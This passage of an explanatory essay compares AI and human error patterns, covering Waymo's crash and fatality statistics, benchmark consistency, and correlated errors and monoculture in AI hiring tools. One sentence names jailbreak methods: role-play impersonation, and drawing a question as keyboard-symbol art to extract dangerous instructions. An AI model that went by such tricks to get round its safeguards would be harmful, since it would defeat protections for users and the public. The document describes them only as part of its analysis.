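Over the same distance, average local drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes. The figures count every crash, whoever was at fault.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the areas where its cars drive most. In these figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Without an adjustment for location, a fleet that moved from Phoenix to San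 Francisco could look more dangerous even if it drove just as well.

Another adjustment raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

It is easy to use mismatched units when comparing human and robotaxi crash rates. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles before somebody hits it has the same record as each of them. But dividing the number of human crashes by the total human mileage makes the robotaxi seem to crash twice as often. Waymo avoids this error by counting the vehicles involved in crashes for both humans and robotaxis.

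The definition of a crash can distort the result even more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that until 2025 self-driving companies had to report incidents as minor as scraping the undercarriage on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. IIHS researchers read the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes.

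On that definition, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million, which was 68% below the human rate of roughly 4. If those crashes were also 22% of all incidents involving the cars, counting every incident would have given a rate of 5.8 per million and made the cars look 45% worse than human drivers.

The IIHS found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure, but its results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both studies may be right, since they cover different years and kinds of crash, though Waymo's adjustment for neighbourhoods may explain part of the difference.

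Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The IIHS agrees that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo does, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about Waymo, not about driverless cars in general. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

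Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including careless ones and those in old vehicles. But a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Robotaxis often travel empty, but this can explain only part of the difference in injuries, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they deployed fell by just as much.

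These objections limit where the result applies, but they do not refute it. On the city streets where it operates, Waymo has far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver. That does not show how it would do in snow or on freeways.

### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo itself says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, but people can easily mistake a claim about injuries for a claim that driverless cars save lives.

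The 3/n rule for a record without failures applies to miles as well as cases. If a fleet drove 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash, we could be 95% confident that its true rate of fatal crashes was below 1.1 per 100 million miles. That limit is only slightly below the American death rate for 2024, which NHTSA put at about 1.2 per 100 million miles and which had been falling.

Waymo's cars have had some serious crashes. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents involving driverless cars for lawyers and researchers, lists a collision in San Francisco on 19 January 2025 as the first fatal one. Waymo doesn't count fatal crashes separately, but includes them in its category of serious injury or worse. It reports 55 fewer crashes in that category than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%, which works out at three crashes instead of the expected 58. The number of fatal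 crashes is therefore probably between one and three, although Waymo leaves out crashes for which it doesn't yet have a police report.

The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 for one event, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

With even one fatal crash, the upper bound is above the national death rate of 1.2. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate is based on people killed and Waymo's is based on its vehicles in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that counts as one death but two vehicles. Assuming there are 1.4 vehicles in fatal crashes for every death, the comparable human rate would be about 1.7, roughly equal to the upper bound for one fatal crash and well below the bounds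 for two or three. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with any national average.

With average luck, a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have to drive about a billion miles before its record could show that it was safer at all. Suppose its true rate were 0.6 per 100 million miles, half the national death rate. In a billion miles it would have about six fatal crashes, for which the upper bound is 11.8 events, or 1.18 per 100 million miles, just below the national rate of 1.2.

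Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so their death rate is probably lower too, unless their few serious crashes are unusually deadly. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it depends on the simulation being realistic. Someone who defends Waymo by comparing it with human drivers can say that its cars seriously injure fewer people. They can also reasonably expect the cars to kill fewer people, but the cars haven't yet driven enough miles to confirm this.

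### Why equal rates may carry unequal risks

Two decision-makers with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm if other people catch more of one's errors than the other's. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI is at a disadvantage because existing safeguards developed in response to human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes if they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Bookkeepers enter every transaction twice, and appeal courts review judges' decisions.

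These safeguards work partly because people can guess where other people will go wrong. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, and someone who makes one mistake in calculus usually makes others. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often admit when they don't know a subject well. Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's mistakes lack these warning signs. The mistakes seem to come at random times and on any subject, so a model may be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It also sounds just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

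The argument can be put in numbers. If a decision-maker's error rate is e and the safeguards catch a share c of the errors, the rate that gets through is

e(1 − c)

Imagine a bookkeeper and a program that each make ten mistakes in 1,000 entries. A reviewer catches nine of the bookkeeper's mistakes, because she knows to look hard at entries in foreign currencies and anything entered late on a Friday. The program's mistakes follow no pattern she knows, and she catches only five. One of the bookkeeper's mistakes therefore gets through, compared with five of the program's. If she continued to catch half of the program's mistakes, it could make no more than two in 1,000 entries to do as well as the bookkeeper after review.

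This objection is strong against a comparison based on test scores, which measure e before anybody has checked the work. It is weaker against a record of what happened in use. Waymo's injury figures, for example, already include any injury caused by an unfamiliar kind of software mistake, and they reflect whatever other road users did to avoid its cars.

A crash rate leaves out dangerous mistakes that cause no crash, such as illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone. Humanoid Liability reports that the school district in Austin documented more than 20 violations by Waymo cars around school buses, and that the pattern led to a software recall in December 2025. A fault in shared software can also repeat across a whole fleet.

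### Questions that are easy for people

Newer models make far fewer elementary mistakes than the early 2025 models Schneier and Sanders wrote about, but the remaining mistakes may still look strange. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 simple questions to 18 recent models, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

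The Google researchers did not take a fair sample of everyday questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five existing models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, a failure by a leading model would seem absurd, and at least three of four people answered it correctly. They then added three close variants of each of the 136 remaining questions, with changes to names, wording or layout. At least one model had to have got each variant wrong too.

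People working alone with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time. Their accuracy was 80.3% on all 315 candidate questions, before the researchers removed those that people found hard. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the final 544 questions correctly on a single try.

This does not prove that the model is better than people at easy questions. The selection of questions favoured people over models, but nearly all the tested models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions. People also answered only the original questions, not the variants. No adjustment can make the 90.8% and 97.8% figures fairly comparable.

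The exam's main purpose was to measure consistency. A model passed a family of four questions only if it answered each one correctly four times, so it needed 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass rate of 92.4%, and the top five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences in accuracy could become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on consistency.

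People did not take the consistency test. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows how many would have given 16 correct answers. The results therefore don't show whether models are less consistent than people.

The scores do reveal something about how a model's errors are distributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get 16 answers right in a row with a probability of

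0.978¹⁶ = 0.70

The actual pass rate of 92.4% is much higher than it would be if every error were independent, so the errors must cluster. They cluster mainly on repeated tries at the same question. The model got all four tries right on 97.5% of questions, almost the same as its success rate on a single try, so it fails a few particular questions nearly every time and answers the rest correctly nearly every time. If failures were independent across the four questions in a family, the pass rate would be 0.975⁴ = 90.4%, close to the actual 92.4%.

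So Schneier and Sanders's description is half right for this model. Its errors do not come and go at random when someone repeats a question, but they hardly cluster by subject, as a person's mistakes in calculus would. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly on every try. A reviewer who finds such a mistake therefore learns little about where to look for the next one.

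People and models also found different categories of question hard. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%, compared with 98% for the average model) and best on questions about pictures (84%, compared with 83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Models struggled to count objects and read text in images, which people found easy. The human mistakes look odd too. For example, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

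Kelly and colleagues caution that only the order of the categories is comparable, because the human figures cover all 315 candidate questions and the models' figures cover only the 136 that were kept. Choosing questions that models fail might also have exaggerated the reversal, although the five models used to choose them showed the same order across all 315. The correlation is good evidence that, on elementary tasks, how hard people find a question is a poor guide to how hard a model will find it. It is much weaker evidence about medicine or law, where the questions are of a different kind.

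### Mistakes that people and models share

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) finds more in common between human and machine errors. It compared wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer made the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two pairs but not the third.

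The researchers started with a program that solves a puzzle correctly and had a language model change a few lines at a time until the program produced a particular wrong answer. This worked for about half of people's wrong answers and slightly more than half of those from two freely downloadable models. The resulting programs suggest that both people and the models oversimplify, using rules that fit only some of the examples and often relying on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how common it is.

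The team then trained classifiers to guess from such a program whether a person or a model had made the error. On these puzzles, the better models made more human-like mistakes. For model settings that solved more puzzles than people did, the classifiers reached an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than chance, compared with 0.68 to 0.77 for settings that were less accurate than people.

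This is evidence against the idea that a machine's mistakes are inherently unlike a person's. But the method reproduces errors close to the correct rule, so the most bizarre answers are probably in the half it could not explain. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. The correlation was still positive, so the reversal in *Humanity's First Exam* does not always hold. A reviewer might recognise a model's wrong answer as the kind a person would give, and still be unable to predict which puzzle would produce it.

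Schneier and Sanders had themselves noticed similarities between AI and human errors. Small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, but they also alter people's answers to opinion polls. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be somebody else, would also work on a person. Others would not, such as when one group got dangerous instructions out of a model by drawing the question as a picture made of keyboard symbols.

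A shared kind of error can also hide a large difference in how often people and AI models make it. In the psychological tests by Hou and colleagues, one task was to name a colour while ignoring a conflicting word. The conflict reduced people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5%, and the average model's from 92.6% to 55.5%. Another task was to say whether a letter matched the one two places earlier. People wrongly reported a match for 7% of ordinary letters and models for 33%, even though the models could still see the earlier letters. The 54 models were all freely downloadable, and many were small, so these rates are a poor guide to the leading systems.

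### When an unfamiliar kind of error outweighs a good average

Organisations can check AI in ways that would be useless or unbearable with people. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers. How much repetition can help depends on whether the model fails the same questions each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, was right 68.7% of the time on one try, and at least one of four tries was right for 83.6% of questions. Repetition could help that model a great deal if something can pick out the correct answer. For GPT-6.2 Astra the figures were 97.8% and 97.9%, so even a perfect way of choosing among its answers would add almost nothing. Changing the wording might help it more, because when it failed a question it seldom failed a variant of it, but the exam did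 not test this method.

Giving a model more time to reason is another option. It made Google's Gemini 4 Carbon much more consistent on mathematical and algorithmic questions, raising its pass rate from 55.1% to 97.5%. On questions with pictures, the rate rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, and misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers in the exam. A firm also can't assume that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one family of questions.

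For pictures, a person may be the best check on a model, because people are good at what models are bad at. This difference makes AI a risky replacement for people but a better partner for them. However, people typically needed a minute to answer such a question, so checking each picture may take more time than the organisation hoped to save.

It is cheaper to have people review only the doubtful cases, but then the system has to flag the answers that are likely to be wrong. Hou and colleagues asked models and people to rate their confidence, and the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.57 for models and 0.71 for people. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own words did about as well as people's ratings, so a firm with access to those probabilities should use them instead of the model's stated confidence.

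Adding a check can change whether the bookkeeping program or the bookkeeper lets fewer mistakes through. Five of the program's mistakes per 1,000 entries got past the reviewer, compared with one of the bookkeeper's. If the firm adds an automatic check against bank records that catches 90% of the program's remaining mistakes, an average of half a mistake per 1,000 entries gets through, which is fewer than the bookkeeper's one. For a fair comparison, the firm would also have to find out whether the bank-record check would have caught the bookkeeper's remaining mistake.

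Human review cannot catch an error that does its harm before anyone can look at it, as when a self-driving car misreads a junction. In such cases, only a record of real use in the conditions where the system will operate can show that its unfamiliar errors are rare enough. Until that record is long enough to show how rare the worst outcomes are, the operator has to limit where the system works and how fast its use expands.

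A low average error rate also gives little protection against someone who looks for the errors on purpose. If a fraud filter wrongly approves an odd pattern that appears once in a million ordinary payments, its average is excellent until a criminal finds the pattern and sends nothing else. Human staff have exploitable weaknesses too, but a clerk may grow suspicious after several identical requests, while a filter that doesn't keep track of past payments will keep approving them. The relevant rate here is how often the system fails when people are trying to make it fail, which testers have to measure separately.

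In other cases the error is invisible because nobody looks where it occurs. The firm that wants to score interviews with AI will meet only the applicants the tool shortlists, so it will notice a hopeless candidate but not a good one the tool rejected. If the tool gives low scores to people whose answers the transcription software garbled, no interviewer will find out, even if the shortlists are better on average than the recruiters' were. The firm can have recruiters listen to a random sample of the rejected interviews. If they find no such mistake in 300, the 3/n rule puts the true share below about 1%. If they find several, the firm should correct the transcripts and rescore those applicants before it relies on the average.

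## Checking for correlated errors and the effects of scale

A thousand recruiters and one screening tool may both be wrong about 2% of applicants and still create different risks. The recruiters' mistakes have many separate causes, while a single flaw in the tool can affect every applicant it scores. An average error rate doesn't show this difference, because correlation makes errors cluster without changing their expected number.

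### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose that each of n decisions has a probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors are related. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from its average, also depends on r, the average correlation between the errors in any two of the decisions. Each decision adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and its links with the n − 1 others add (n − 1)rp(1 − p), so the total is

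np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

On average, 1,000 decisions at a 2% error rate produce 20 errors. If r is 0, the variance is 19.6 and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 4. Nearly every batch of 1,000 then contains between 10 and 30 errors. If r is 0.5, the variance is about 9,810 and the standard deviation is about 99.

A batch can't have fewer than zero errors, so a spread of 99 around an average of 20 means many good batches and a few very bad ones. For example, 707 of the 1,000 decisions might depend on a shared component that fails in 2% of batches and makes all 707 wrong, while the other 293 go wrong independently. That gives an r of 0.5. Out of 100 batches, 98 would have about six errors each and the other two would have about 713 each. A firm that inspected a few batches would probably see only good ones and conclude that the system makes about a third as many errors as it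 really does.

Even a slight correlation between errors matters when there are many decisions. With an r of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of errors in 1,000 decisions is about 15, more than three times what it would be if the errors were independent.

If every error costs the same small refund, the firm can largely ignore the correlation, because it does not change the average cost. Correlation matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. A hospital that can call back and re-examine 50 patients a day can handle 20 mistakes, but 713 would overwhelm it.

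Correlation also weakens second opinions. The probability that two decision-makers with the same error rate are both wrong about a case is

p² + rp(1 − p)

If two opinions each have a 2% error rate, both are wrong in one case in 2,500 when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0, and in about one in 98 when r is 0.5. When the first opinion is wrong, the second is right 98% of the time if r is 0, but only 49% of the time if r is 0.5.

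A similar problem arises when several organisations use the same screening tool, since it can reject the same good applicant everywhere they apply. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that going from one acceptance to none usually hurts far more than going from two to one, a difference that average error rates do not capture.

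### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether buying AI systems from different vendors makes their errors independent, using two existing collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both had got wrong, because two accurate models would often agree simply by being right.

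In one collection, with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrongly would agree a third of the time by chance. On average they agreed 60% of the time. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree more. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs. Buyers who all choose the best models available may therefore get similar mistakes even from different vendors.

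Correlated errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had some of the models mark the others' answers. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

The team also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. When 20 firms each picked one of 20 language models at random to rank real résumés, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been 75% if all the firms had used the same model, and 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, if each firm had ranked applicants at random.

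But random ranking is a poor standard for a job market. All 20 firms should reject an applicant with none of the necessary skills, and competent recruiters working separately would do so. The 20% therefore includes people the models rejected correctly as well as people they rejected wrongly.

### Shared flaws or hard questions

Exam questions raise the same problem. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, their errors are independent, and all questions are equally hard, both models will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. Suppose instead that neither model ever fails on the easier half of the questions, and each fails on 40% of the harder half. Each model still scores 80%, but both are wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of questions. Joint failures double because the questions vary in difficulty, even though the models' errors on the harder half are independent.

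Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the independence baseline. Nikhil Garg had also co-written the study by Kim and colleagues. The new baseline came from a standard method of analysing exams, in which the probability of a correct response is

Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The researchers treated every possible answer as a separate item, so the baseline also allowed for wrong answers that tempt everybody.

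Most of the apparent correlation disappeared on the same kind of exam data. Some pairs of models that had looked strongly correlated now looked slightly less alike than independent models would. This suggests that models fail on the same questions largely because those questions are hard.

A second experiment cast doubt on that reading. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation between them, although the models probably share designs and training data. When they added models from other companies, OpenAI's models appeared correlated again. The method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, it counts the questions in that blind spot as hard and can fail to detect that the models are alike.

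Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right for the collection dominated by the big companies' models. In a more varied collection of 451 models, they found two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to accuracy or subject, and they concluded that some monoculture exists there. They also proved that a baseline with enough adjustable parameters can account for any pattern of agreement, so a correlation figure means little unless its author says what the baseline allows for.

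When every available program misses the same tumour, the patient is harmed whatever the reason, but a hospital choosing between programs and doctors needs to know the reason. If doctors would miss the tumour too, hiring them will not help, but if only the programs miss it, doctors could catch it. The hospital can test this directly by giving doctors the same cases.

### Whether people fail together

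Toups and colleagues tested for correlated errors using 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be cancerous or harmless. They compared two well-known AI models with two board-certified dermatologists. The two models were wrong about the same images more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. So were the two dermatologists, and their excess overlap was larger.

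This is good evidence against assuming that a second doctor is an independent check. But it covers only two doctors and two models, and separate teams built the models. If two clinics use the same fixed program, both will get the same answer about the same image, so the second clinic adds nothing. The finding therefore does not address the worry about one product taking over a whole field.

Images that were hard for the dermatologists also explain part of why the models failed together. The models failed together about as often as independent models would on images that both dermatologists had judged correctly, but still more often than expected on images that both had got wrong.

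However, shared difficulty cannot explain all of the shared failures. Toups and colleagues also examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 11 collections of text, images and speech. On one set of spoken digits, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. Difficulty alone could account for the pattern across all 11 collections only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. In a set of photographs of faces that ten people had labelled by emotion, all three systems were more likely to fail when the people disagreed, but they also failed on some faces that everyone labelled the same way.

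Better average accuracy did little to reduce the errors that systems share. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for judging whether a text is positive or negative became 2.5 percentage points more accurate on one collection of texts. It stopped misjudging 78 texts that both rival systems got wrong, but it began misjudging 78 others that they also got wrong, so the number of texts that all three got wrong did not change.

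People seem to have a clearer advantage in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three language models from different companies to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro cites an older study that reported a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If forecasters have equally large errors, averaging three of them reduces the variance of the error by only 15% at the models' correlation of 0.77, but by 53% at 0.2, the middle of the human range.

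Part of that correlation comes from how Spiro measures error, as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never met and knew nothing about the questions. The human figure also comes from different questions. A fair comparison would have people and models forecast the same events and account for how predictable each event was.

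### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. On average the models recommended 58% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

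Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of its applicants, 3% (0.418⁴) would have got none. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got none, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. A more careful baseline, which used each position's own rejection rate, was also lower than the actual rate of systemic rejection for every number of applications.

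In a few cases different employers used the same model, but few applicants were assessed by the same model twice. A more common cause was probably that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them. Models that weigh the same results similarly will tend to produce the same decision, so an applicant who played badly once could be at a disadvantage with every employer using pymetrics for most of a year.

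The researchers compared this with a large audit of American employers by the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 big companies between 2019 and 2021. In that audit, systemic rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess they found may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic assessment.

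The two sets of data are not alike enough to support this. Real applicants differ in merit, and employers who judge merit even moderately well will agree about many of them without sharing any software. In an invented example, half the applicants are strong and half are weak. Each of four firms, deciding separately, rejects 20% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones. Each firm rejects half of all applicants, so the independence baseline predicts that 0.5⁴, or 6%, will fail everywhere. The true figure is

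0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 21%

More than three times as many applicants fail everywhere as the baseline predicts, with no monoculture at all.

The audit could hardly have shown this effect, because its designers made the applications equally appealing. They also did not usually send the same application to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to decide which applications counted as coming from one person. They did this by matching applications on characteristics such as name, race, gender, age group and club memberships, though home addresses could differ. These "people" differed so little in merit that the results could look independent even if all 108 companies had the same idea of a good employee.

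The audit isn't a human baseline either, because some of the companies probably used screening software from various vendors. The companies were also filling entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened people around the world for jobs up to director level.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the job well. Their data show that ten applications through one vendor give a person fewer real chances than ten independent decisions would, but they do not show that recruiters would have given the same person more chances. To find out, researchers would need to have recruiters at several firms and several of one vendor's models assess the same real applicants, and then obtain records of how those applicants performed at work.

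The team also ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers then limited each applicant to jobs connected with those they had actually applied for. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent. Someone who can keep applying is unlikely to be locked out completely, but the search will take longer.

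### Whether monoculture is unfair

Even if recruiters are just as arbitrary as a screening tool, they are not all arbitrary in the same way. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, build an objection to monoculture on this difference:

1. An employer who picks people for an arbitrary reason, such as a shared love of puns, does not necessarily wrong the people turned away.
2. Other employers have other quirks, so a rejected applicant can try elsewhere.
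3. If many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, the applicant meets the same quirk again and again.
4. Exclusion from a large part of a job market is a serious harm that requires a justification.
5. An arbitrary criterion cannot provide one.

The objection directly answers the defense that recruiters have silly reasons too. It holds even if the tool makes no more mistakes than recruiters do and treats no group worse. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, and do not demand that every employer have good reasons.

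In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that monoculture does not leave more people without work, because a person can usually take only one job. When the first firm hires the applicant at the top of a shared ranking, the second firm hires the runner-up. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people go without, however many algorithms the firms use. Raghavan had helped start the debate with an earlier paper on the dangers of monoculture, and he also co-wrote the study of question difficulty.

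Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. If the firms share one ranking and all six possible rankings are equally likely, C gets no job in the two that place C last, or one third of the time. If the firms rank the candidates independently, there are 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely combinations. The first firm hires someone else in the four rankings that put A or B on top. The second firm then hires the remaining rival in the three rankings that place that rival above C. C therefore gets no job in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 combinations, which is also one third.

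Multiplying rejection rates does not give a forecast of unemployment. Systemic rejection means that an applicant received no recommendations in the pymetrics data, and no interview offers in the simulation by Kim and colleagues. Neither measures how many people are without jobs, and employers with vacancies to fill may lower their standards or look again.

But the example assumes that nobody knows anything about the rankings in advance. Once a candidate knows that the shared algorithm marks her down for something irrelevant, her chance is no longer one third. It is little comfort to her that someone else will get the job she would have had. Hedden and Raghavan could answer that separate algorithms would have excluded someone else instead, perhaps just as unfairly. That would answer a complaint about how many people lose out, but it would not give the justification that Creel and Hellman ask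 for.

The disagreement is sharper over repeated rounds of hiring. C has a one in three chance of going without work for three years running if a random shared ranking never changes, but only one in 27 if the firms draw a new one every year. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also leave the same person out repeatedly. For instance, one firm may rank the candidates A, B, C and the other C, B, A. B gets no job that year, or the next if both firms reverse their rankings. How long someone stays excluded therefore depends on how often their scores change. A buyer can ask the vendor about this, and scores that stay on file for 330 days are a reason for concern.

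Hedden and Raghavan concede two other objections, at least when the shared algorithm is no better than each of those it replaces. One is that many independent judgements contain more information than one. An earlier paper by Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg showed that two firms can each do better by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm and yet hire worse people overall. The second firm to hire learns nothing new from a ranking the first has already used, but its own assessment, even if less accurate, might reveal a good candidate whom the shared algorithm ranked too low. So an AI tool that beats each recruiter individually may still do worse than all the recruiters together.

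The size of this effect depends on how independent the recruiters are. Hedden and Raghavan point out that managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents, so a thousand recruiters provide far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

Hedden and Raghavan concede one other objection, that a shared system may stop exploring. If a good candidate gets a few unlucky early results, an algorithm that always picks whoever looks best now may never try that person again, and under monoculture there is no other algorithm that might. They call this perhaps the most compelling objection. In their simulations, separate algorithms produced better hires over time than one shared algorithm of similar quality.

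A single system that combined all the separate assessments did even better in most of the tests. But building one from hiring managers' judgements would mean continuing to ask every manager, which might defeat the purpose of the software.

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, and their main argument does not apply to diagnosis. A job one applicant loses goes to another, but there is no fixed number of correct diagnoses to share out. If every clinic's software misses the same tumour, no other patient benefits, and a patient whom another clinic could have diagnosed correctly may die. The case against monoculture is therefore stronger in medicine than in hiring, unless doctors would have missed the tumour too.

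### When a second model is a second chance

A vendor might promise to reduce the risk by training several models and having a different one reassess rejected applicants. Whether this helps depends on why the first model failed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors due to chance in training from errors due to gaps in the data.

Training usually involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights. If a model gets an applicant wrong but most other random choices would have led to the right answer, training again on the same data may well correct the mistake. But if the data contained nobody like the applicant, every model trained on it may make the same mistake.

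Suppose that one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career, such as ten years in a profession that no longer exists. A random sample of 1,000 people will contain nobody of this kind with a probability of

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%

Ten models trained on that sample would all share the gap, so adding more of them would not help. A larger sample would, since the probability of the gap falls to 5% with 3,000 people. A rejected applicant who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask whether the second model was trained on different data, or whether a person will review the application.

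### One fault and one repair for a whole fleet

Self-driving cars show most plainly how scale can both spread a fault and make it easier to deal with. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. The department called the cars' repeated entry into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

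If a driverless car steers into a work zone, every car running the same software might make the same mistake, whereas a human driver's error is little guide to how the next driver will behave. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes doesn't rule out such a shared error, since it covers only city streets.

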